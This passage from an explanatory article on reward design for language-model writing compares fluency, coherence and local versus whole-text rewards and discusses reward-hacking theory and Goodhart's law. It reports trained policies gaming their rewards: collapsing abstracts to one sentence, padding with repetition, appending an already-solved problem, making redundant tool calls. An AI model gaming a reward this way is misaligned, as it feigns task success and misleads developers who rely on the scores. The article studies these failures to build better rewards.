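and otherwise it is 0. The consistency judge first has to report whether the chapter contains an explicit contradiction. If it does, the instructions cap the score at 4 out of 10. They also list things that only look like contradictions, such as characters' lies, dreams and established supernatural rules.

As a result, a contradiction that lowers C from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces the reward by 0.125, however long the chapter is. In the earlier example of a 400-token text, a contradiction lowered a perplexity-based fluency score by only about 0.01. The policy can still get a high reward for a contradictory chapter, because half the reward is for the notes. With C at 0.4 and the other two scores perfect, R is 0.85.

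| Training steps | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Writing quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.6 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 16.8 | 4.60 |
| 32 | 14.4 | 4.86 |
| 48 | 12.1 | 5.20 |

Contradictions fell by 22% over 48 steps, with no loss of writing quality. This is the most direct evidence that a reward can train consistency across chapters, but it comes from a single run tested on 20 prompts. The judge that counted the contradictions also belongs to the same family as the judges that gave the rewards. The trained model still had far more contradictions than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had 6.4 per 10,000 words with the same system and no training.

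A judge can also miss a larger share of the contradictions in a longer text. When one judge read a whole story at once, the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words fell by roughly 40% as stories grew from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by about as much again at 100,000, even though the writing had not improved. Wan and Chen therefore asked it to look for errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words, while using everything before them as evidence. With that restriction, the judge found explicit contradictions planted by the researchers as reliably in very long stories as in shorter ones. A whole-text reward thus seems to work better when the judge checks a limited passage against the whole.

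### Whether judges separate fluency from coherence

A rubric with separate lines for fluency and coherence is only useful if the judge scores the two separately. In 2024, Hu and colleagues tested this by damaging short texts, mostly summaries, in 18 ways and asking GPT-3.5 to score each version on 11 criteria. The table shows how far three of the average scores fell.

| Damage | Coherence | Fluency | Overall |
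|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading connectives added | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Redundant wording | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong verb forms | 0.98 | 2.43 | 1.30 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1.16 | 3.27 | 1.70 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.09 |

Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score almost eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order. Human annotators had confirmed that sentence order should affect coherence. GPT-4 detected the intended damage more often, but it was even more likely to lower scores on unrelated criteria because of bad grammar. Telling the judge to consider only the criterion being scored helped slightly and unreliably.

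If a reward adds up all the criteria, putting a fault under the wrong heading does little harm, because the total falls either way. The overall scores in the last column matter more. Conflicts with the source lowered the overall score by 3.09, so GPT-3.5, unlike perplexity, was very sensitive to one kind of contradiction. But disordered sentences barely lowered the score, and a policy trained on it would have been penalized about 14 times as much for spelling mistakes as for putting its sentences in the wrong order.

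These judges are now old. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) tested the newer Gemma-3 and Qwen-3.5 on 320 summaries from the SummEval collection. It measured their agreement with experts on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Criterion | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency with the source | 0.64 | 0.53 |
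| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | −0.11 |

Both judges agreed moderately with the experts about coherence and worse than chance about fluency, the reverse of what language models' reputation would suggest. One explanation for the fluency result is that the instructions asked for text without formatting problems, and every summary in the collection is in lower case. Experts had given nearly all the summaries high marks for fluency, so a judge that took a point or two off each one would systematically disagree with them even if it ranked the summaries well. A constant deduction would cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group mean.

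*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* supports the view that judges can rate fluency. Its authors scored 1,200 continuations without knowing which model had produced them, and their scores agreed adequately with their judge's. Those texts ranged from good prose to strings of one repeated word, so they were easier to rate than summaries that are nearly all fluent are to rank.

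Other evidence is less favourable. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of medical uses, reports that judges do poorly on coherence, redundancy and grammar in clinical summaries, and that BERTScore, an older metric that compares a text with a reference, sometimes agrees with experts more than they do. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that judges confuse fluency with relevance and tend to interpret criteria differently from how the prompt defines them. A developer would therefore benefit from repeating the damage test with their own judge and kind of text before training on the scores.

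### What policies learn from a judge

Even a judge that does well on existing texts can fail once a policy trains against it. When Motwani and colleagues trained a policy on a fixed rubric, its reward rose steadily to near the maximum, but its win rate against the starting model did not improve consistently. The stories also became more repetitive. Their score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 before training to 13.58, whereas training with pairwise comparisons and gradually added criteria lowered it to 7.52.

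The rise is much smaller than the one Yoon and colleagues produced with a likelihood bonus, and the cause is probably different. A judge is more likely to overlook repetition than to reward it. GPT-3.5 overlooked it in the table above, where redundant wording lowered the overall score by only 0.10 points. The fixed rubric also narrowed what the policy wrote, and a policy that keeps using the same rewarded devices will repeat itself. The policy's entropy fell to 73% of its initial value under the fixed rubric, compared with 93% under the new method.

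Some of the fixed-rubric stories also contained stray non-English tokens. One opens with a reporter who "had covered small-town oddities for", then gives a meaningless string of characters instead of a length of time. The next sentences are readable. A human editor would stop at the first line, but the judge evidently accepted such stories often enough for the errors to survive training.

A fluency reward based on average perplexity would do little to fix this, because one improbable token barely changes the average over a whole story. A rule that flags single tokens with extreme surprisal would work better, though it would also flag some unusual names.

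Training too long on a reward for coherence can also make the writing worse overall. Motwani and colleagues trained several models, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. On average, the models kept improving on their chosen criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The researchers' method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps.

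Training on a rubric can also lead the policy to neglect whichever criterion is hardest to satisfy. In an example from *Focal Reward* (2026), a user wants to write a story about a researcher who unleashes an ancient curse. The rubric has criteria for a good story and for suggestions on how to develop it. A model trained with fixed weights on the criteria wrote seven chapters, a prologue and an epilogue, but offered no meaningful suggestions. It did well on the criteria that were already nearly satisfied and neglected the one for suggestions, which was not. A policy could neglect coherence in the same way when coherence is the hardest criterion to satisfy.

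### Staying fluent without a fluency reward

Even when a judge scores the whole text, a developer might add a perplexity term to keep individual sentences fluent. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) found that a policy can stay fluent without one. They wanted to train a Norwegian assistant but had no Norwegian examples of good answers. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of Norwegian text, used 1,000 English examples to teach it the format of a conversation, and then trained it by reinforcement learning on its own Norwegian answers. The judge rated qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, and fluency was not an explicit part of the reward.

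Five native Norwegian speakers compared the fluency of answers to 100 prompts. Counting ties as half, the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons against a model that had imitated machine-translated answers, and 91.8% against Mistral Nemo, which had served as its judge. The trained model can't have learned its Norwegian from Mistral Nemo, because Mistral Nemo's was so much worse.

Samuel and colleagues then repeated the training with eight different judges and measured fluency with a classifier trained on native speakers' corrections and on clumsy translations. The judges themselves scored between 39.0 and 84.2, while the policies trained with them all scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between a judge's fluency and its policy's was only 0.067. In a longer run, fluency stayed at about 93 after the first 50 steps.

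Their explanation is that the policy trains only on text it wrote itself. If it starts out fluent, every answer that training might reinforce is already in good Norwegian. Training it to imitate translated answers, by contrast, makes its writing more like the slightly unnatural sentences in those translations.

The result covers only one language, and the measures assess sentences more than whole texts. The training also included a KL penalty, which limited how far the policy could drift. Motwani and colleagues' main method had no such penalty, and adding one removed almost all of its advantage on FictionBench. A penalty strong enough to protect fluency can therefore also prevent the improvement the judge was meant to produce, so researchers have to find the right weight by experiment.

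Some policies stop writing well without a fluency reward. One example is the policy that answered "config" in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, where a program scored responses by checking only the constraints. Samuel and colleagues' judges read the whole response, so such an answer would have scored badly even without a fluency criterion.

A separate fluency reward can do little to improve a policy that already writes well and trains on its own samples under a competent judge. If the reward keeps rising with likelihood, it can also introduce repetition. A fluency check is still useful because judges overlook stray tokens and redundant phrases. It is safer as a minimum standard, like the lower limit in CALIF, or as a measurement that developers monitor during training but don't reward.

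## What the case shows about rewards that measure only local quality

A fluency reward belongs to a large family of rewards that score the parts of an output and then add or average the results. If a text has parts s₁ to sₙ and the scorer f reads each one without the others, the reward is

R = [f(s₁) + f(s₂) + … + f(sₙ)] / n

Two texts get the same reward whenever their parts have the same scores, even if the parts of one text fit together badly. Reordering a text's sentences is the simplest example, but contradictions give a stronger result. Suppose a story consists of one of two opening sentences and one of two closing sentences. The numbers in brackets are the sentences' scores, and each cell gives the story's total.

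| | "Her brother met her at the station" (0.8) | "She had no brother or sister to call" (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| "Marta has a brother" (0.9) | 1.7, coherent | 1.5, contradictory |
| "Marta is an only child" (0.7) | 1.5, contradictory | 1.3, coherent |

The scores of the two coherent stories add up to 3.0, and so do the scores of the two contradictory ones. These totals would match whatever each sentence scored, because each pair of stories uses all four sentences once. So no method of scoring the sentences separately, however good, can rank both coherent stories above both contradictory ones.

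The reward measures only local quality because it scores each sentence separately. If each sentence is scored in context, a contradiction can affect its score, although averaging weakens the effect, as it does in perplexity.

### Missing a fault and encouraging it

A reward can fail to measure a fault without making it more common. If a model contradicts itself in 2% of its stories and the reward doesn't measure contradictions, the reward doesn't directly push that figure up or down. The omission does harm when the fault is the easiest way to raise the reward. Suppose Marta sells her bicycle early in a story. Because an earlier mention makes a word more predictable, a fluency reward may score a later sentence in which she rides the bicycle above one in which she takes the bus, and training could then raise the 2%.

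Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for when a proxy can mislead. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks in the opposite order to the true goal:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is the average reward a policy earns. A proxy still passes the test if its only fault is that it gives some policies the same score, because a tie does not count as a reversal.

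In their example, a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but never reverses the true ranking. A reward for cleaning only the attic does reverse it, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Roughly, a designer can safely leave things out of the reward if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes.

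Coherence matters too much to leave out of the reward, because a reward that measures only fluency can rank a contradictory story above a coherent one. For example, if a coherent story has a fluency score of 0.74 and a contradictory one has 0.75, the reward ranks the contradictory story higher, though most readers would choose the coherent one. The two stories tie only when they are equally fluent.

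Skalse and colleagues prove that reversals are almost unavoidable. If policies may choose their actions at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The argument is simplest when a policy can pick at random, at the start, which of two other policies to follow. If no policy is best under both rewards, or none is worst under both, there is already a reversal. Otherwise, both rewards can be rescaled so that the shared worst policy gets 0 and the shared best gets 1. Suppose some policy then gets 0.8 from the proxy and 0.4 from the goal. A mixture that follows the best policy 60% of the time and the worst policy otherwise gets 0.6 from both. This is a reversal, because the mixture ranks below the original policy under the proxy but above it under the goal.

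This result applies to nearly every practical reward, so it can't tell a developer which ones are dangerous. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition arguably too strict, since training may never reach the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the result of optimisation with a base policy, such as the model before training. The proxy must correlate with the goal on the base policy's behaviour. It is hackable if

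J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict.

A fluency reward can fail by favouring repetitive text or by ignoring contradictions. The texts with the lowest perplexity are repetitive, so a policy that maximizes the reward is far worse than a competent starting model. Training with a direct likelihood bonus moved a real policy in that direction. When a contradiction earns no extra reward, whether the trained model produces it depends on how coherent the starting model was and on what else the reward favours.

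### Which Goodhart effects are at work

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the **regressional** form of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus an error, so choosing the highest scores also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The fluency reward's failure to measure coherence is mostly regressional. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where a goal has several causes and the metric reflects only some of them. Selecting for fluency then gives texts that are more fluent but no more coherent than usual.

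**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. For example, beam search finds repetitive loops that have low perplexity, and any link between lower perplexity and better writing does not hold for them.

In a **causal** failure, an action changes the metric without changing the goal. Repetition is also a failure of this kind. Correct grammar makes a sentence both readable and predictable, but copying the sentence only makes the text more predictable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar problem with length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

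In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. This isn't needed to explain the experiments on fluency rewards, because the update rule reinforces whatever happened to score well. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify backfiring incentives as adversarial, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Training on a reward loosely resembles that example.

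*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows why some proxies fail much worse than others. It models the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If very large errors are common enough, with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's, a higher M goes with a lower G among the top scores. Repetition resembles these large errors, since it is rare in ordinary samples but can raise the score by more than any improvement in the writing. The comparison is informal, because a fluency reward's errors depend on the text rather than being random noise. But it suggests that a good correlation on ordinary samples is weak evidence that a reward is safe to optimise.

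### Eight criteria and a one-sentence abstract

The same problem arises when a reward adds up scores for separate criteria instead of separate sentences. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write artificial biology abstracts that could replace a private collection of real ones. Each prompt listed eight attributes, such as the research area, the organism studied and the type of experiment. Adding noise during training protected the privacy of the original abstracts, but the share of attributes that the generated texts matched fell from 66% to 53%. Hu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise that share. A language model identified the attributes of each generated abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the prompt.

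The share of matches rose, but MAUVE, which compares the generated collection with the real one, fell sharply. The policy had learned to write one-sentence summaries, although the real abstracts average about 300 tokens. One summary, about whether "larval synaptic plasticity is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation" in fruit flies, scored 8 out of 8. The word "experimentally" earned the point for laboratory work, and the mention of fruit flies earned the points for the organism and for a sample made up of animal replicates.

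The reward had no criterion for whether an abstract describes a study from question to result. Missing context was not the cause, because the language model received the whole text. A single sentence was probably the safest way to get all eight points, since each additional sentence risked contradicting an attribute and couldn't raise a perfect score. The training included a KL penalty, but it didn't prevent the collapse.

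The repair added whole texts as a standard. For each prompt, the original generator wrote several abstracts, and the researchers kept the one that matched the most attributes. The policy then trained on the reward and on imitating these abstracts at the same time:

loss = loss_RL + γ × loss_imitation

The weight γ fell from 2 to 0.5 during training. The new policy matched about as many attributes as the one trained on the reward alone, and its MAUVE score stayed high. The abstracts it imitated were written by a model trained on complete abstracts, so they had the length and structure that the eight criteria did not cover.

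### Sameness across texts

Even a reward that judged coherence perfectly would miss one fault if it scored each text separately. Let s(x) be the score of text x, and G(x) the probability that the generator writes it. Franca and Tong extend their argument about perplexity to any such score, because the average can never exceed the best single score:

Σ G(x) s(x) ≤ max s(x)

A generator reaches this maximum by writing one top-scoring text every time. If a perfect critic scores three stories 9, 8 and 8, a generator that writes all three equally often averages 8.33, and one that writes only the first averages 9. The average again adds up scores for parts, but here each part is a complete text and the whole is the collection of texts. When a policy answers many prompts, the same argument applies to each prompt. Always giving the same answer may be right for a factual question, but not for a request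 for a story.

The argument applies to ratings by people or judge models and to comparisons with a fixed set of opponents. In Franca and Tong's results, for example, CoBit-M scored 0.545 on Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a generator's samples share, while human text scored 0.050. The judge Nemotron still rated CoBit-M third among the 12 trained models, because it compared individual samples and had no information about how similar each model's other samples were.

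A training objective can avoid this problem by making a text's score also depend on how often the policy writes it, as the KL penalty does. Developers can also measure variety across samples during training.

### The case for local rewards

Local rewards have the advantage of showing the policy where it went wrong. This is hard to learn from a single score for the whole text, a difficulty researchers call the credit assignment problem.

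Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared the two approaches by training GPT-2 Large to write less toxic continuations of up to 48 tokens. Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector, supplied both rewards. One policy received a single score for the finished text. The other received a reward after each sentence:

reward for sentence j = toxicity(sentences 1 to j − 1) − toxicity(sentences 1 to j)

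On the test set, the average of the highest toxicity among four samples fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Toxicity also fell faster with the sentence rewards, and perplexity stayed closer to the original model's.

This reward is given after each sentence, but if later rewards count in full, the total depends only on the whole text. Suppose toxicity is 0.1 at the start and then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after three sentences. The rewards are 0, −0.5 and 0.1. They add up to −0.4, which is the starting toxicity minus the final toxicity, because the intermediate values cancel. The separate rewards make it possible to trace the problem to the second sentence without changing the goal. A developer could do the same with a coherence score if the score worked on unfinished texts.

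In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a question-answering model with three reward models, each based on a different kind of marked error. One scored each clause for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for completeness. For comparison, they trained another question-answering model on people's overall preferences between answers. People rated the model trained with three rewards better in 30.5% of comparisons, worse in 24.5%, and tied in the rest.

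Specific errors were also easier to judge than overall quality. Annotators agreed more often about them, and the completeness model chose the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preferences. However, most of the improvement was in facts and completeness. After training with local feedback, the share of clauses that the first reward model passed as relevant, non-repetitive and coherent stayed at 0.513. Training with overall preferences lowered it to 0.482.

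Later work supports local rewards mainly for long tasks. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), Zhao, Cao and Hu trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers using software tools. They rewarded one policy only for the finished edit. They also rewarded another for each step, with the weight of the step rewards falling to zero partway through training. On the longest task, which took more than 60 steps, the step rewards raised the final score from 0.201 to 0.293, a relative gain of about 46%. On three tasks of 30 to 40 steps, the relative gain was at most 10.4%.

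A reward can also score parts that are too small. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) found that rewards for single tokens worked worse than rewards for whole steps, and suggested that very fine-grained rewards add noise.

### Combining local and whole-text rewards

These results suggest adding local rewards when the task is long and local scores are more reliable than a score for the whole output. Local rewards help less when the policy already does well on the quality they measure, such as when a model writes fluent sentences from the start.

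The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = w_local × local score + w_whole × whole-text score

The weights determine how large a gain in local quality is needed to offset a loss of coherence. If they are equal, a rise of 0.3 in the local score offsets a fall of 0.3 in coherence. Tripling the weight on coherence raises the local gain needed to 0.9, but the policy can still trade coherence for local quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists difficult calibration and conflicting signals as the weaknesses of combining rewards in this way.

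The question-answering experiment shows this trade-off. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on the relevance reward from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of clauses without relevance errors rose from 0.425 to 0.637. But the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 0.860 to 0.760, and the completeness score fell from 0.241 to −0.231. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of its source passages, which raised completeness.

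A policy can also collect local rewards without doing the task better. When Zhao and colleagues held the weight of the step rewards fixed, those rewards kept rising while the policy made redundant tool calls and completed fewer tasks. It ended with lower scores than the policy trained only on finished edits, except on the longest task. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 preserved the early benefit and gave the best overall score, 0.447, compared with 0.413 for training on finished edits alone.

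*ScalePRM* (2025) reports two opposite failures in training on step-by-step solutions. When the reward gave 40% weight to the average step score and 60% to the final verdict, solutions grew longer and longer. Dividing the step rewards by the number of steps instead led the policy to write everything as a single step. Rewards for whole answers also failed. One policy attempted the problem and then appended a different problem that was already solved, and the reward model gave the whole answer full marks.

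Taking the lowest score instead of the sum stops good parts from compensating for a bad one. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on mathematics problems. With summed step scores, training soon collapsed, because introductory remarks about how to approach a problem scored well and the policy learned to write those without solving anything. With the lowest score, the policy did about as well as one trained on checked final answers, in only 30% as many training steps. Adding checked answers for 10% of the problems improved it further.

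Using the lowest sentence score is no better at detecting contradictions between sentences that the scorer reads separately. In the table of Marta stories, one contradictory story has a lowest sentence score of 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for one coherent story. But Cheng and colleagues used a scorer that reads all the earlier steps. If such a scorer gives a contradictory sentence a low score, taking the minimum prevents the other sentences' scores from hiding it.

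Limiting how much each score can contribute also reduces what a policy gains by trading one score for another. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a reference answer's score from each reward and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at 0 and 1. In one test, the policy trained on this limited reward won 70.8% of length-adjusted comparisons with the starting model, compared with 0.1% for the policy trained on the unlimited reward.

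Fu and colleagues applied the sigmoid to a single reward, but it would also help with two. Suppose a policy raises its advantage in fluency from 2 to 6 and lets its advantage in coherence fall from 2 to 0. An equally weighted sum of the raw scores rises by 2. With the sigmoid applied to each score, fluency gains about 0.12 and coherence loses about 0.38, so the total falls. Smaller trades of coherence for fluency could still raise the total.

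Another option is to score each part by what it contributes to the whole. The toxicity reward does this exactly. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) proposes adding to each step's local score an estimate of its effect on the outcome, so that a step that looks good but belongs to a failed attempt loses credit. The combined score is still a weighted sum, so a large enough local score can outweigh the penalty.

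A developer can prevent fluency from making up for contradictions by giving the fluency reward only when a judge finds none in the text. Text with contradictions that the judge misses will still earn the reward. If every sample fails the condition, the policy has nothing to learn from, so the developer may need to start with a graded coherence score and add the condition once some samples can meet it.
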